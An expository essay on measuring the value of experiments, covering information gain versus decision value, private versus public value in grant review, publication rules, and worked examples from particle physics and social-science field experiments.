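One run of test A is worth nothing to the regulator, but two independent runs are worth 0.14. If both are positive, her probability is 94.1% and she approves the drug. The first run provides 0.278 bits of information and the second provides 0.182. The first therefore provides most of the information, but it has no decision value unless a second will follow. If she judged each run by its immediate effect on her payoff, she would never run the test.

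For the same reason, free information can make people willing to pay for more. *Free Information Acquisition* (2023) finds that someone who expects free information later may acquire more now than she otherwise would. If the regulator knows she will get one free run of test A, she would pay up to 0.14 for a second. Without the free run, she would pay nothing for a single run.

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved in 1984 that, under certain conditions, the first tiny amount of information has zero marginal value. A very weak experiment barely moves the investigator's belief, so her best action barely changes, and her old action is still almost as good as the new one. If larger amounts of information do have value, returns must therefore increase over some range. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) lists the consequences,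 including that nobody buys information in small quantities and that people tend to specialise in producing it.

Chade and Schlee point out that the result can fail when two actions are tied before the experiment, because even slight evidence then breaks the tie. In the guessing task, a test that is right 51% of the time is already worth 0.01. The result can also fail when evidence is rare but conclusive. A version of test B that revealed the truth only one time in a hundred would still be worth 0.005 to the regulator.

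The 51% test provides 0.0003 bits, and a 52% test provides about four times as many. Mutual information therefore also has zero slope at 50% accuracy, but it is positive for any test better than chance. A single run of a test like A has no value for the approval decision until its accuracy passes 90%, at which point it already provides 0.53 bits.

### Better on average, but more often uninformative

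An investigator might want the best chance of learning something, rather than to learn the most on average. DeGroot has an example in which this aim favours the worse experiment. If one hypothesis is true, a reading is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 3. If the other is true, it is equally likely to fall anywhere from 1 to 4. She learns nothing from a reading between 1 and 3, because it is equally likely under both hypotheses, while any other reading shows which one is true. Suppose a cheaper instrument shows only whether the reading is above 2.

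The full reading is better for every decision, since she could work out the cheap instrument's result from it. If she starts at even odds, the full reading gives her a third of a bit on average, while the cheap instrument gives her only 0.082 bits. But a funder who counted how many studies had changed anyone's mind would choose the cheap instrument, because it always moves her belief to 67% one way or the other, while the full reading leaves it unchanged two times out of three.

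### Bits about questions nobody needs answered

The measure counts bits about whatever the investigator includes in the state, regardless of how much each question matters. Suppose the state includes both whether a vaccine works and which of a thousand equally likely volunteers arrived at the clinic first. Checking the attendance register would then provide about ten bits of information, and running the vaccine trial would provide at most one.

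Pruss (2025), in *Comparing experiments*, compares weighing everyone in a geology department to the nearest 100 kilograms with weighing a thousand random people around the world to the nearest kilogram. The worldwide sample gives a much better estimate of average human weight, but weighing the department is more useful if it is planning a caving trip and its harnesses are rated for people under 150 kilograms. He therefore compares experiments only relative to a chosen set of questions.

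If we don't specify which question we want answered, declining to experiment can look informative. In *The epistemic value of experiments*, Pruss (2026) imagines a coin lying on the ground and a person who is 75% likely to bend down and look at it. If he looks, he gets 1 bit about the coin and 0.4 bits about himself, or 1.4 bits in total. If he doesn't, he learns that he did something he was only 25% likely to do, which is worth 2 bits (the post gives 4, apparently by mistake). By that count, he should not look. But if the only question is which side of the coin is up, he should look, because looking is worth 1 bit and not looking is worth zero.

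### What do people choose to find out?

Psychologists have tested whether people choose questions by how many bits of information the answers provide or by how much the answers improve their decisions. In *Experience matters*, Nelson, McKenzie and colleagues (2010) had 129 students classify pictures of plankton into two species, one of which made up 70% of the specimens. Two features, such as the eye and the claw, gave clues to the species. The students guessed and were immediately told whether they were right, until they had mastered the probabilities. The 113 students who did so typically needed between 700 and 1,100 trials, depending on the condition. They then had 101 more trials in which they could uncover only one feature before guessing.

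A computer search had chosen the probabilities so that rival measures conflicted as strongly as possible. In one condition, the first feature had a form that appeared in 24% of the rarer species and never in the common one. The second had a form that appeared in 57% of the common species and never in the rarer one. The second feature gives more information (0.280 bits against 0.135) but is useless for guessing the species, because the common species is the best guess whether or not the form appears. Even when the form is absent, the common species is still very slightly more likely. The first feature raises the chance of a correct guess by 7.2 percentage points.

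In this condition, 82% of the students preferred the first feature, and the median student uncovered it 97% of the time. Across all four conditions, between 82% and 97% preferred the feature that was better for guessing. In a follow-up experiment, two features were equally good for guessing, and only 12 of 22 students preferred the one that gave more bits. A sizeable minority (6 of 20) chose the feature that gave more bits in just one case, where only that feature could ever give certainty.

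The results were very different when students read the same probabilities as percentages, without the training. In the condition described above, only 27% preferred the feature that was better for guessing. A student's choices in one version of the task did not predict her choices in the other.

Every correct guess in the plankton task counted equally, so the decision value of a query was exactly how much it improved the chance of a correct guess. The experiment shows that people with enough practice can find the query that suits their task, but it provides little evidence about what they want to know when they have no task.

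Other experiments suggest that people often want information they can't use. In *Uncertainty and Denial*, people preferred to learn the outcome of an event even when they had no obvious decision to make. This preference was stronger when the event was more probable, when more money was at stake, and when they stood to lose money instead of gaining it. The expected information in bits can't explain this pattern, because it doesn't depend on the stakes and, for a yes-or-no outcome, is highest at a probability of 50%. In *People adaptively use information to improve their internal states and external outcomes*, subjects could ask for information about a gamble, but on some trials a computer decided whether to take the gamble, so the information couldn't help. Subjects asked for information more often when the gamble had a higher expected value, which fits a preference for good news.

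People may also gather too much information when it is useful. Szkup and Trevino (2025), in *Biases in Information Choice and its Use*, found that subjects persistently acquired more information than was optimal, both in a game with other players and when deciding alone.

### When nobody knows how the result will be used

Lindley meant his measure for experiments whose purpose is knowledge, so it may not identify the most useful experiment for an investigator with a particular decision to make. The best defence of the measure is that research results often have many uses that nobody can list in advance. To apply this defence to tests A and B, suppose different people will use the result, and each will act if the probability that the drug works is above a personal cutoff. Test A is more valuable to anyone whose cutoff is between 25% and 75%, and test B to everyone else.

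An investigator who doesn't know the cutoffs has to average over them. If she spreads them evenly, which amounts to using the Brier score, test A scores 0.09 and test B scores 0.05. Counting bits gives more weight to cutoffs near 0 and 1, as Frankel and Kamenica's results imply, but test A still scores higher, at 0.278 to 0.2. Test A is the reasonable choice if she has no idea who will use the result. If she knows that most users will be drug regulators who need at least 90%, she should choose test B.

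An experiment's mutual information also limits its decision value. Let R be the most she could gain plus the most she could lose by switching away from the action she would take now. The experiment's decision value to her is at most R√(I/2), where I is the mutual information in nats. (The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far probabilities can move for a given KL divergence.) In the guessing task R is 2, so the 51% test can be worth at most 0.02, and it is worth 0.01. An experiment with almost no information is therefore almost useless for any decision with moderate stakes. But an informative experiment can also be useless. If the regulator chose test A for its bits, she would still reject every drug whatever the result, so the test would not improve her decisions.

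## Whose beliefs should count?

The regulator choosing between two drug tests uses her own probabilities both to forecast the result and to work out how it would change her beliefs. Most scientists can't rely on their own beliefs alone, because they also have to satisfy grant panels and journal referees, who may start from very different beliefs.

Gross and Bergstrom separate two choices that Lindley's measure combines: whose probabilities weight the possible outcomes, and whose shift in beliefs counts. If the investigator's own beliefs are used for both, the result is the experiment's private value, which is the expected information gain of the earlier examples. If she weights the outcomes by her probabilities but counts the shift in her peers' beliefs, she gets the public value. Reviewers judging a proposal can make the same two calculations with their own probabilities instead of hers.

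### Four values for one experiment

The belief shift that outcome y causes in an investigator with prior P is v(y, P), and the probability she gave y beforehand is p_P(y). For a peer with prior R, these quantities are v(y, R) and p_R(y). A bar marks an average over the whole community.

| Value | Who cares about it | Formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private value to the investigator | An investigator following her curiosity | Σ p_P(y) v(y, P) |
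| Public value to the investigator | An investigator who wants to publish | Σ p_P(y) v̄(y) |
| Private value to reviewers | A grant panel whose members consider their own learning | Average over R of Σ p_R(y) v(y, R) |
| Public value to reviewers | A grant panel whose members consider the field's learning | Σ p̄(y) v̄(y) |

With the logarithmic score, the investigator's private value is the mutual information of state and outcome, and the reviewers' private value is the average of their mutual informations. The public values are generally not mutual information. The earlier derivation works only if the forecast of the outcome and the posterior come from the same prior, and multiplying the investigator's forecast by her peers' posterior gives a joint distribution that doesn't match anyone's beliefs.

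The investigator gives her hypothesis a 70% probability. Suppose her peers all give it 20%, and everyone agrees that her usual test is right four times in five.

| | Positive result | Negative result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her probability of the result | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Her peers' probability of the result | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Shift in her belief (bits) | 0.174 | 0.337 |
| Shift in her peers' belief (bits) | 0.322 | 0.117 |

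A positive result would raise her peers' probability from 20% to 50%, and a negative one would lower it to 5.9%. They would learn more from the positive result, which she thinks is almost twice as likely as they do. She therefore expects their beliefs to shift by 0.62 × 0.322 + 0.38 × 0.117 = 0.244 bits, slightly more than the 0.236 bits she expects for herself. Using their own probabilities, her peers expect to learn only 0.182 bits. Since they all agree, 0.182 bits is both the private and the public value of the experiment to a panel of reviewers.

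The public value can exceed the 1-bit limit on mutual information for a yes-or-no question. The investigator would expect an error-free test to shift her peers' beliefs by 1.72 bits, which is the sum of her uncertainty (0.88 bits) and the KL divergence of her belief from theirs (0.84 bits).

Her peers would put the expected shift from her usual test at 0.244 bits, which is the relevant figure if they will be her referees. By her own probabilities, she expects the test to improve their forecast of the state by 0.509 bits on average, a larger figure because she thinks they start out badly wrong.

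### Life on Mars

Gross and Bergstrom illustrate the four values with an experiment that would settle whether there is life on Mars. Before the experiment, 70% of researchers in the field are almost sure that there is no life, and 30% are almost sure that there is. Researchers who turn out to be wrong value what they learn at 1, and those who turn out to be right value it at 0.

A curious investigator values the experiment at 0, because she expects it to confirm what she already believes. If she wants to publish and believes there is no life, she expects the result to surprise 30% of her peers, so the public value is 0.3. If she believes there is life, the public value is 0.7.

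Reviewers who consider only their own learning also value the experiment at 0. If they consider the whole field's learning, 70% of them value it at 0.3 and 30% value it at 0.7, for an average of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. So a panel could reject an experiment as uninformative even though it is certain to change the minds of at least 30% of the field.

Valuing every surprise at 1 understates the difference between private and public value, at least when measured by the logarithmic score. If "almost sure" means 99.9%, the experiment has a private value of 0.011 bits to each reviewer and a public value of about 4.2 bits.

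### Curiosity, publishing and grants

Real experiments are noisier, and people are usually less certain. In Gross and Bergstrom's numerical study, each research question has two competing claims. A study of the question yields a measurement from a normal distribution. The distribution's centre depends on which claim is true, and its standard deviation is half the distance between the two possible centres. Someone who picked the claim whose centre was nearer to the measurement would be right 84% of the time, so these studies are a little more accurate than the investigator's usual test. Gross and Bergstrom value belief shifts using the Brier score, so a shift is worth the squared change in probability.

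An investigator who follows her curiosity prefers questions on which she is evenly split. If she already favours one claim, she expects that the study will probably confirm it, which wouldn't shift her beliefs much.

An investigator who wants to publish chooses questions differently. Gross and Bergstrom first consider a "lone wolf" who gives a claim probability p, while everyone else gives it probability r. She prefers questions on which she strongly disagrees with the others, because she expects the results to surprise them. Her ideal question is one where she is certain of the answer and her peers are largely, but not completely, convinced of the opposite. If they were completely convinced, they would dismiss a surprising result as a fluke.

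The investigator's own test shows the same pattern in bits. Suppose she is certain that her hypothesis is true:

| Her peers' probability for the hypothesis | Shift she expects in their belief (bits) |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.20 |
| 33% | 0.31 |
| 50% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.09 |

Peers who start at 1% would move only to 3.9% after a positive result, so she has little reason to challenge them with this test, however wrong she thinks they are. Gross and Bergstrom suggest this may be why research on a question stops once a field considers it mostly settled, even if some reasonable doubt remains.

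If an investigator who works alone needs a grant, her own beliefs don't affect the calculation. The reviewers use their probabilities both to forecast the result and to value it, so her best strategy is to propose a study of a question on which they are evenly split.

Investigators rarely disagree with everyone else, since they belong to the field. Gross and Bergstrom therefore also simulate a field in which each question divides researchers into two camps. The majority camp's share is equally likely to be anything from 50% to 100%, and each camp shares one belief, drawn at random between 0 and 1. Each of 50 investigators samples 15 questions, takes a randomly chosen researcher's belief on each, and pursues the question that scores highest.

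When the simulated investigators want to publish, most choose questions that divide the field and on which the community as a whole somewhat doubts the claim they favour. When they want a grant from reviewers who consider how much they themselves would learn, they choose questions that almost everyone considers about equally likely to go either way. When the reviewers consider how much the field would learn, the investigators choose mild controversies in which two camps hold roughly balancing views and neither is too entrenched to change its mind.

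The beliefs in the simulation are random numbers, not data about any real field, so it shows only what the assumptions imply. But its main lesson doesn't depend on those numbers. An investigator can benefit from a private hunch if her peers judge the finished result, but not if they judge the proposal. Gross and Bergstrom conclude that proposals will inevitably be more cautious than the work in prestigious journals. The research they call high-risk looks risky to reviewers, who doubt that it will produce a surprising result, but the investigator may be confident of success.

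"Inevitably" seems too strong, because the reviewers in the model learn nothing from the investigator's confidence. If she has worked on the problem for years and gives the hypothesis 70%, a reviewer who gives it 20% might reasonably treat her confidence as evidence and raise that estimate before forecasting the result. Persuasive pilot data in a proposal can have the same effect.

### Why a disagreement can sink a proposal or save it

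Gross and Bergstrom also prove a general result about experiments that reveal the state with certainty. Compared with unanimity at the same average belief, disagreement among a panel's reviewers lowers the experiment's value if they consider their own learning and raises it if they consider the field's learning.

The first half follows from the concavity of entropy. An error-free experiment removes all of a reviewer's uncertainty, so her private value is the entropy of her belief. Concavity means that the average entropy of several beliefs is no higher than the entropy of their average. For example, two reviewers who are nearly sure of opposite answers each have almost no uncertainty, but their average belief is an even split.

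For the second half, one reviewer expects an error-free experiment to shift a peer by the peer's surprisal at the true state, averaged using the reviewer's own probabilities. Averaging this expectation over all the reviewers who might make the assessment replaces those probabilities with the panel's average belief. Under a proper score, the average belief is the forecast with the lowest expected surprisal, so a peer who holds any other belief has more to learn than one who holds the average. The same proof works for every strictly proper score, and a weaker form works for every measure that is valid in Frankel and Kamenica's sense.

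Suppose half the panel gives the hypothesis 70% and half gives it 20%, for an average of 45%. In bits, the two tests are worth:

| | Everyone at 45% | Split panel, own learning | Split panel, field's learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error-free test | 0.993 | 0.802 | 1.204 |
| Test that is right 80% of the time | 0.275 | 0.209 | 0.237 |

The top row agrees with the theorem. The bottom row shows why the theorem needs an error-free experiment. With the noisier test, disagreement lowers the value even if reviewers consider the whole field, because the people with the most to learn are also the hardest to persuade, and this test is too weak to change their beliefs much. A funder who wants to end a controversy therefore has to pay for a decisive experiment, as well as tell reviewers to consider the whole field.

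Gross and Bergstrom say that funders often don't specify whose learning reviewers should consider. They suspect that reviewers judging work far from their own specialty rely on their own beliefs because they don't know how opinion in the field is divided. A panel discussion can help by revealing disagreements.

### Each side expects to win

An investigator who disagrees with her peers expects the evidence to move their beliefs toward hers. *Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2020) proves that this is a general feature of Bayesian reasoning.

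In the running example, the investigator expects her test to raise her peers' probability from 20% to an average of 33.2%, closer to her 70%. Her peers expect it to lower hers from 70% to an average of 54%, closer to their 20%. She would expect a better test, right nine times in ten, to raise her peers' probability to an average of 46.6%, and an error-free test to raise it to an average of 70%. By the theorem, the more informative the experiment is in Blackwell's sense, the closer each side expects the other's probability to move to its own, on average.

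For a yes-or-no question, the theorem needs no further conditions, and Kartik and colleagues note that it is equivalent to Francetich and Kreps's result that evidence raises the expected probability of whatever is true. With more than two states, the theorem concerns average estimates. It then requires that one person's prior lean consistently towards higher values than the other's, and that higher readings consistently favour higher states. If the readings don't meet the second condition, one person can expect the evidence to push the other further away.

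Both sides also expect to disagree less after the experiment. The gap between the investigator and her peers is now 50 percentage points. She expects it to shrink to 36.8 points, and they expect 34. They can all support the experiment as a way to settle the dispute, while disagreeing about who will change their minds. An unlucky result can still widen a gap. If two people start at 20% and 1%, a positive result moves them to 50% and 3.9%, which widens the gap from 19 points to 46.

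The investigator's public value is therefore only as accurate as her judgment. If her peers' forecast of 20% is better than hers, her test will shift their beliefs by 0.182 bits on average, less than the 0.244 bits she expected. An overconfident researcher will keep choosing projects that she wrongly expects to surprise her peers.

### Which results deserve attention?

A journal with limited space faces a related problem. In *Which Findings Should Be Published?*, Frankel and Kasy (2022) ask which results it should print if the public will use them to choose a policy. Publication has a cost c, which can represent the attention a paper draws away from others. The journal and the public share a prior, so the distinction between private and public value doesn't arise.

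If the policy should match an unknown quantity and the loss is the squared error, the journal should print a result that moves the public's best guess by at least √c. For a prior with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, and an estimate X with standard error S, the rule is to publish when

|X − μ₀| ≥ (1 + S²/σ₀²) √c

The astronomer's best guess was 10 Earth masses, and her prior and her instrument's error each had a standard deviation of 2. If c is 1, the journal should print her reading only if it is at most 8 or at least 12, which has a probability of about 48%.

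The rule differs from the usual test of statistical significance. Suppose the public expects an effect of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a study reports an effect four standard errors away from 0. If the standard error is 0.1, the estimate is 0.4 and moves the public's best guess by 0.4. If the standard error is 1, the estimate is 4 and moves it by 2. If the standard error is 10, the estimate is 40 but moves it by only 0.4, because the study is so noisy. Gross and Bergstrom rely on this last result when they say that a community will dismiss a surprising finding as a fluke.

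Choosing which results to publish by how far they move beliefs biases the published estimates. Frankel and Kasy prove that published estimates are free of bias only if the decision to publish does not depend on the estimate. If journals print only effects more than 1.96 standard errors from zero and the true effect is zero, no published study's 95% confidence interval will contain the true effect. A journal can avoid this and still select studies by their precision. In the astronomer's case, it would print any measurement with a standard error below about 3.5 Earth masses, whatever the reading.

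Some journals now accept Registered Reports on the strength of the design, before anyone has results. This prevents researchers and editors from selecting the striking findings. But Gross and Bergstrom expect it to favour cautious questions for the same reason that grant review does. Together, the two papers suggest that a journal distorts the record if it waits for the results, but loses the investigator's hunches if it doesn't.

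Frankel and Kasy qualify their rule. A result that leaves the public's best guess unchanged is worthless if the public acts once and no more evidence will arrive, but it can be worth printing if another study is on the way, because a precise null result stops a noisy later study from misleading people. It can also be worth printing if the audience is divided, since it pulls outlying beliefs towards the centre. If the journal instead aimed to print estimates close to the truth, it would prefer unsurprising results.

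Jagadeesan and Viviano (2025), in *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind*, add researchers who pay for their own studies and run them only if the chance of publication is high enough. If accurate experiments are very expensive, the journal may do better to encourage cheaper, less accurate ones, because making the expensive ones worth running would require publishing many dull results. If researchers can also manipulate their findings, the best rule raises the cutoff above which publication is guaranteed and publishes results just below it with some probability. Some manipulation still occurs under this rule, because preventing it completely would mean publishing too many results that change nobody's decision. Everyone in this model also shares a prior, so it can explain how costs affect research but not how disagreement affects it.

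### Designing an experiment for someone else

Statisticians had considered separate priors for different people long before Gross and Bergstrom applied the idea to peer review. Etzioni and Kadane (1993), in *Optimal Experimental-Design for Anothers Analysis*, study how to choose a sample size when one party designs the experiment and another, with the same goals but different beliefs, analyses the data. *A Bayesian-Geometric Reading of Classical Model-Based Optimal Design* (2026) gives the example of a teacher who knows the true answer and chooses the data that will teach a student the most. If the teacher is unsure of the answer, the objective has the form of a public value, in which the shift in the student's beliefs is averaged over the data predicted from the teacher's prior. When the two priors are the same and the shift is the KL divergence, the objective reduces to Lindley's measure.

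Clinical trials have a practical reason to separate the design prior from the analysis prior. *Bayesian design and analysis of external pilot trials for complex interventions* (2019) uses a design prior that expresses everything the planners believe but a deliberately vague analysis prior, because regulators are unlikely to accept a sponsor's own beliefs. The sponsor can still use those beliefs to decide whether the trial is worth running.

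Sometimes the designer doesn't know what the audience believes. In Burt's *Towards agreement*, the experimenter plans a study that, under the experimenter's own prior, will probably lead everyone in a class of people with different priors to the correct decision. *Learning What to Learn* (2025) instead looks for a design that, for every prior in a given set, performs well compared with what someone who knew more about the audience could have achieved. Both approaches suit an investigator who must persuade sceptics she has never met, and neither requires her to guess the average reader's belief.

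### Do real reviewers behave this way?

The evidence on grant review broadly fits the model, but most of it is indirect. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) cites a 2022 study by Veugelers and colleagues which found that the European Research Council's selection process penalised high-risk research. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) describes a bias in the council's decisions against applicants with a history of such research. The bias arose mainly in the first round, when panel members see only a short project description and the applicant's CV. The model can explain this, since a short description gives reviewers little reason to adopt the applicant's view of what the experiment will find. But an applicant's record of risky work is a rough proxy for a belief about a particular hypothesis, and reviewers might also worry about feasibility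 or their own reputations.

Gross and Bergstrom cite a survey of scientists who had received rapid COVID-19 grants from a private programme called Fast Grants. Of these, 78% said that with steady, unrestricted funding at their current level they would change their research direction "a lot", and 44% said they would pursue hypotheses that others consider unlikely. These answers suggest that reviewers' beliefs constrain what people propose, but the question was hypothetical and the respondents had chosen an unusual funder.

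*Choose Your Moments* comes closer to testing the distinction between a reviewer's own learning and the field's. A large sample of biomedical researchers chose between hypothetical projects to fund in this experiment. They preferred projects on which reviewers' scores disagreed, whereas funding agencies typically average the scores. The preference was strongest among scientists with the most expertise on the proposal, and it weakened but didn't vanish when budgets were tight. This fits Gross and Bergstrom's guess that experts are more likely to consider the whole field. However, reviewers' scores can differ for many reasons besides disagreement about the hypothesis, such as doubts about the project's methods. A direct test would require asking reviewers for their probabilities before they scored a proposal, and none of these studies did that.

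### Importance, careers and competition

Gross and Bergstrom describe how incentives shape research, without judging whether the effect is good for science. Their comparisons hold best between questions of similar importance. A credible antiviral drug for COVID-19 may deserve a trial even if everyone thinks it will probably fail, because a small shift in belief about the drug matters more than a large shift about a topic few people care about. Bits don't measure importance, so a funder would have to weight them by how much each question matters.

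The model also treats each choice of project as a single event, so it doesn't need to specify whose beliefs are correct. But scientists choose projects one after another, and those whose hunches keep failing may run out of funding. That should remove some overconfident scientists, though the model doesn't show how quickly. It also leaves out competition. If many researchers see the same chance to surprise the field, an investigator may do better with a less informative experiment that nobody else is running. And in a heated controversy, reviewers may reward results that support their side instead of results that change their minds.

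The assumption most likely to fail in a real dispute is that everyone agrees on the likelihood. Suppose the investigator's peers suspect that her test comes out positive 60% of the time when the hypothesis is false, instead of 20%. A positive result then raises their probability for the hypothesis from 20% to just 25%, a shift worth 0.011 bits instead of 0.322. She would do better to spend her next grant showing that the test works.

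## How much have actual studies taught, by this measure?

Few researchers have calculated belief shifts for real experiments, because someone has to write down what people believed beforehand. Knuteson (2007) did this for particle physics in *A Quantitative Measure of Experimental Scientific Merit*. He wanted review committees to rank planned experiments by their expected drop in entropy, and finished ones by the KL divergence of posterior from prior. He calls both quantities scientific merit.

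Knuteson uses base-10 logarithms, so one unit of merit is 3.32 bits. A result is worth one unit if it raises the probability of the right answer tenfold, to near certainty. He counts only what he regards as qualitative changes in knowledge. Learning whether the Higgs boson exists counts, but learning whether its mass is 115 or 160 GeV does not.

### Scoring the search for the Higgs boson

In 2007, physicists at the Tevatron, a collider near Chicago, were looking for the Higgs boson, the last undetected particle in the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles and forces. Knuteson estimated that the field gave the Higgs a 95% chance of existing, and that the Tevatron had a 10% chance of seeing it if it did.

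If physicists are 95% confident that the Higgs exists, their uncertainty is 0.086 units. The Tevatron search has a 9.5% chance of detecting the particle, which would reduce the uncertainty to zero. It has a 90.5% chance of detecting nothing, which would lower the probability that the Higgs exists only to 94.5% and leave 0.093 units of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.905 × 0.093 = 0.084 units, so the search has a merit of 0.002 units, or less than a hundredth of a bit. Even a perfect search could not have a merit above 0.086 units, because physicists are already so confident.

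Here are some of his other scores for planned work:

| Planned experiment | Merit | Cost ($ million) | Merit per $ million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All searches at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) | 7 | 5,000 | 0.001 |
| Global search of Tevatron data for anything unexpected | 1.4 | 0.3 | 5 |
| Mu2e, a search for muons turning into electrons | 0.2 | 100 | 0.002 |
| Tevatron search for the Higgs boson | 0.002 | 10 | 0.0002 |
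| Tevatron search for one hypothetical particle, the gluino | 0.00007 | 0.1 | 0.0007 |

To estimate each collider's chance of a discovery, Knuteson started from the view he thought physicists held in 1990, that the first particle outside the Standard Model would be about as heavy as the W and Z bosons, or slightly heavier. He then removed the combinations of mass and interaction strength that later experiments had ruled out. This gave the Tevatron's second run a 20% chance and the LHC, which CERN was about to switch on, a 90% chance. He divided the Tevatron's chance evenly among the thousands of ways of plotting its data, so any one targeted search had a chance of about one in 100,000.

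For Mu2e, he used shows of hands at seminars attended by more than 600 physicists. About 35% expected experiments to confirm supersymmetry, a theory that gives every known particle a heavier partner. He halved this figure to 18% because he saw no strong reason to think supersymmetry would or wouldn't produce the effect Mu2e looks for.

The costs favour the global search because he counted only the physicists' time for an analysis of existing data, but the whole machine for the LHC. He admits that this accounting is ambiguous, but it does support the practical suggestion that the Tevatron publish its data in a usable form. He estimates that a search like the one for the gluino would then cost $100 instead of $100,000, and its merit per dollar would rise a thousandfold.

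### Surprising discoveries and expected ones

When an experiment settles a question, its KL divergence is the negative logarithm of the probability the field had given to the answer.

| Finished work | Prior probability | Merit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discovery of the tau lepton, a heavy relative of the electron (1970s) | 0.1% | 3 |
| Discovery of the J/psi, which persuaded physicists that quarks are real (1974) | 1% | 2 |
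| Discovery of the upsilon, the first evidence of a fifth quark (1977) | 30% | 0.5 |
| Nothing new at the Tevatron's first run or at LEP, CERN's previous collider | 70% | 0.15 |
| Discovery of the top quark (1995) | 95% | 0.02 |

Physicists had built the Tevatron largely to find the top quark and were almost sure it was there, so by this measure they learned less from finding it than from failing to find anything else. Knuteson knew that many colleagues would object to this ranking. He answered that they should propose a better measure, since every funding decision relies on some measure, even if nobody states it.

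### Do the rankings survive different priors?

Knuteson claims that reasonable changes in the priors usually leave the conclusions unchanged. This holds for his ranking of the tau lepton above the top quark. If physicists had given the tau a 10% chance and the top quark only 80%, the tau would still score 1 and the top quark 0.1. But he also says that the tau's merit robustly equals that of all the other past results he lists combined, which depends on his choice of a 0.1% prior for the tau. At 1%, the tau scores 2 and the others total 2.8.

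He first put Mu2e's chance of finding anything at about one in 1,000, for reasons he says "did not withstand interrogation." That estimate would have given Mu2e a merit of 0.003 instead of 0.2. Its rank by merit would have been the same, but its rank by merit per dollar would have dropped from second to fifth.

The LHC's score depends much more on something other than the chance of a discovery. Knuteson assumed that a discovery could have any of 100 million equally likely explanations and that the data would pick out the right one. The LHC's expected merit is then

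−[0.9 × log₁₀(0.9 × 10⁻⁸) + 0.1 × log₁₀(0.1)] = 7.3

and 7.2 of those units come from the 100 million, a number he doesn't derive. If the only question is whether an experiment will find something new, the Tevatron's global search scores 0.22, Mu2e scores 0.20 and the LHC scores 0.14. The LHC is then the worst of the three, because he was already 90% sure of the answer. So I think his claim of robustness is fair for many of the probabilities but not for the list of possible states, which matters more at the top of his table.

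### What the Large Hadron Collider found

Knuteson gave the LHC a 90% chance of a major discovery beyond the Higgs boson in its first five years, and a 10% chance of finding the Higgs boson "and nothing else."

In July 2012, physicists at the LHC's two largest experiments, ATLAS and CMS, announced that they had found the Higgs boson, with a mass of about 125 GeV. Physicists at the LHC have since found dozens of new composite particles, but these are combinations of quarks already in the Standard Model. By the start of 2026, they had not confirmed any particle or force outside the model.

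Under Knuteson's formula, the LHC outcome he gave a 10% probability is worth −log₁₀(0.1) = 1 unit, or 3.3 bits. Any of the discoveries he hoped for would have been worth 8 units. Finding the Higgs boson alone is worth only 0.02 units, so by this measure nearly everything the LHC taught the field came from what it didn't find. With 1 unit, the LHC still ranks above every finished result in his table except the tau lepton and the J/psi.

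A single 10% event doesn't show that his forecast was unreasonable, but a weakness of the forecast is that he never gave any probability to there being no new particle to find. His 1990 prior assumed that one existed and gave only a 1% chance that it was heavier than 1,000 GeV. He updated carefully on every null result, but each one only shifted probability to masses that experiments hadn't yet searched, which raised his estimate of the LHC's chances of finding the particle.

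The figure of 1 also depends on whose beliefs are measured. A physicist who thought a discovery was 50% likely would have learned 0.3 units from the same data, and one who was 90% sure that the LHC would find nothing else would have learned 0.05. The question is still open, since CERN plans to collect far more data with an upgraded machine in the 2030s.

The Higgs boson scores low partly because the calculation ignores its mass. If physicists had thought every whole number of GeV from 115 to 160 equally likely, learning the mass to the nearest GeV would have added 1.7 units, raising the discovery's score almost to that of the J/psi.

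### Lawn signs and citizenship

Mikhaeil and Green apply their measure, the Wasserstein-2 distance between prior and posterior, to social science. In one example, Green and other researchers ran four experiments to test whether lawn signs win votes. They randomly chose districts to receive a few dozen signs each, then compared the candidate's vote share there with the share in districts without signs.

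Almost nobody had studied the question, so Mikhaeil and Green took their prior from the lukewarm advice in books by campaign professionals. The prior is a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The table adds the KL divergence for each step, calculated from the same prior and estimates.

| Experiment | Estimated effect (standard error) | Belief afterwards: mean, standard deviation | Wasserstein-2 distance | KL divergence (bits) |
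| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.5 (1.7) | 2.2, 1.6 | 4.0 | 1.13 |
| 2 | −1.4 (5.7) | 1.9, 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 1.8 (0.9) | 1.9, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.46 |
| 4 | −1.2 (2.6) | 1.6, 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.08 |
| All four together | | 1.6, 0.7 | 4.6 | 2.11 |

The four distances add up to 5.4, more than the overall distance of 4.6, because the best guess rose and then fell part of the way back. The divergences add up to 1.69 bits, which is less than the overall divergence.

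The third experiment was the most precise, yet it scored a fifth as much as the first, mainly because it came later. If it had come first, it would have moved beliefs by 4.5, and the original first experiment, coming second, would have moved them by only 0.2. So a funder who used these scores to reward researchers would mostly reward whoever ran the first experiment. The first experiment's score would also fall from 4.0 to 1.6 if the prior had a standard deviation of 2 points instead of 5.

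Their other example is a trial by Hainmueller and colleagues, the first randomised test of whether becoming a citizen raises an immigrant's income. The trial followed 1,454 legal residents of New York, some of whom won vouchers by lottery to cover the application fee. Among people who became citizens only because of the voucher, income rose by an estimated 0.074 standard deviations. The standard error was 0.121, so the result was far from statistically significant.

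Earlier studies had often found large gains, but critics suspected that people with higher incomes were more likely to apply. Mikhaeil and Green therefore try two priors. One is normal, with a mean and standard deviation of 0.3. The trial moves both to 0.11, a distance of 0.27. That is 0.9 of the prior's standard deviation, slightly more than the 0.8 for the first lawn-sign experiment. The other prior rules out any harm to income but allows for a large benefit, and the distance is 0.34. By either prior, the field learned a good deal from a result that many journals would have considered a failure.

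### When a null result teaches more

Abadie (2020), in *Statistical Nonsignificance in Empirical Economics*, argues that this is common. He considers readers who learn only whether a result was statistically significant. Since the prior is the average of the possible posteriors, the less likely result has to move beliefs further. For any value of the unknown effect,

(proportional change in its probability after non-significance) / (proportional change after significance) = P(significant) / P(not significant)

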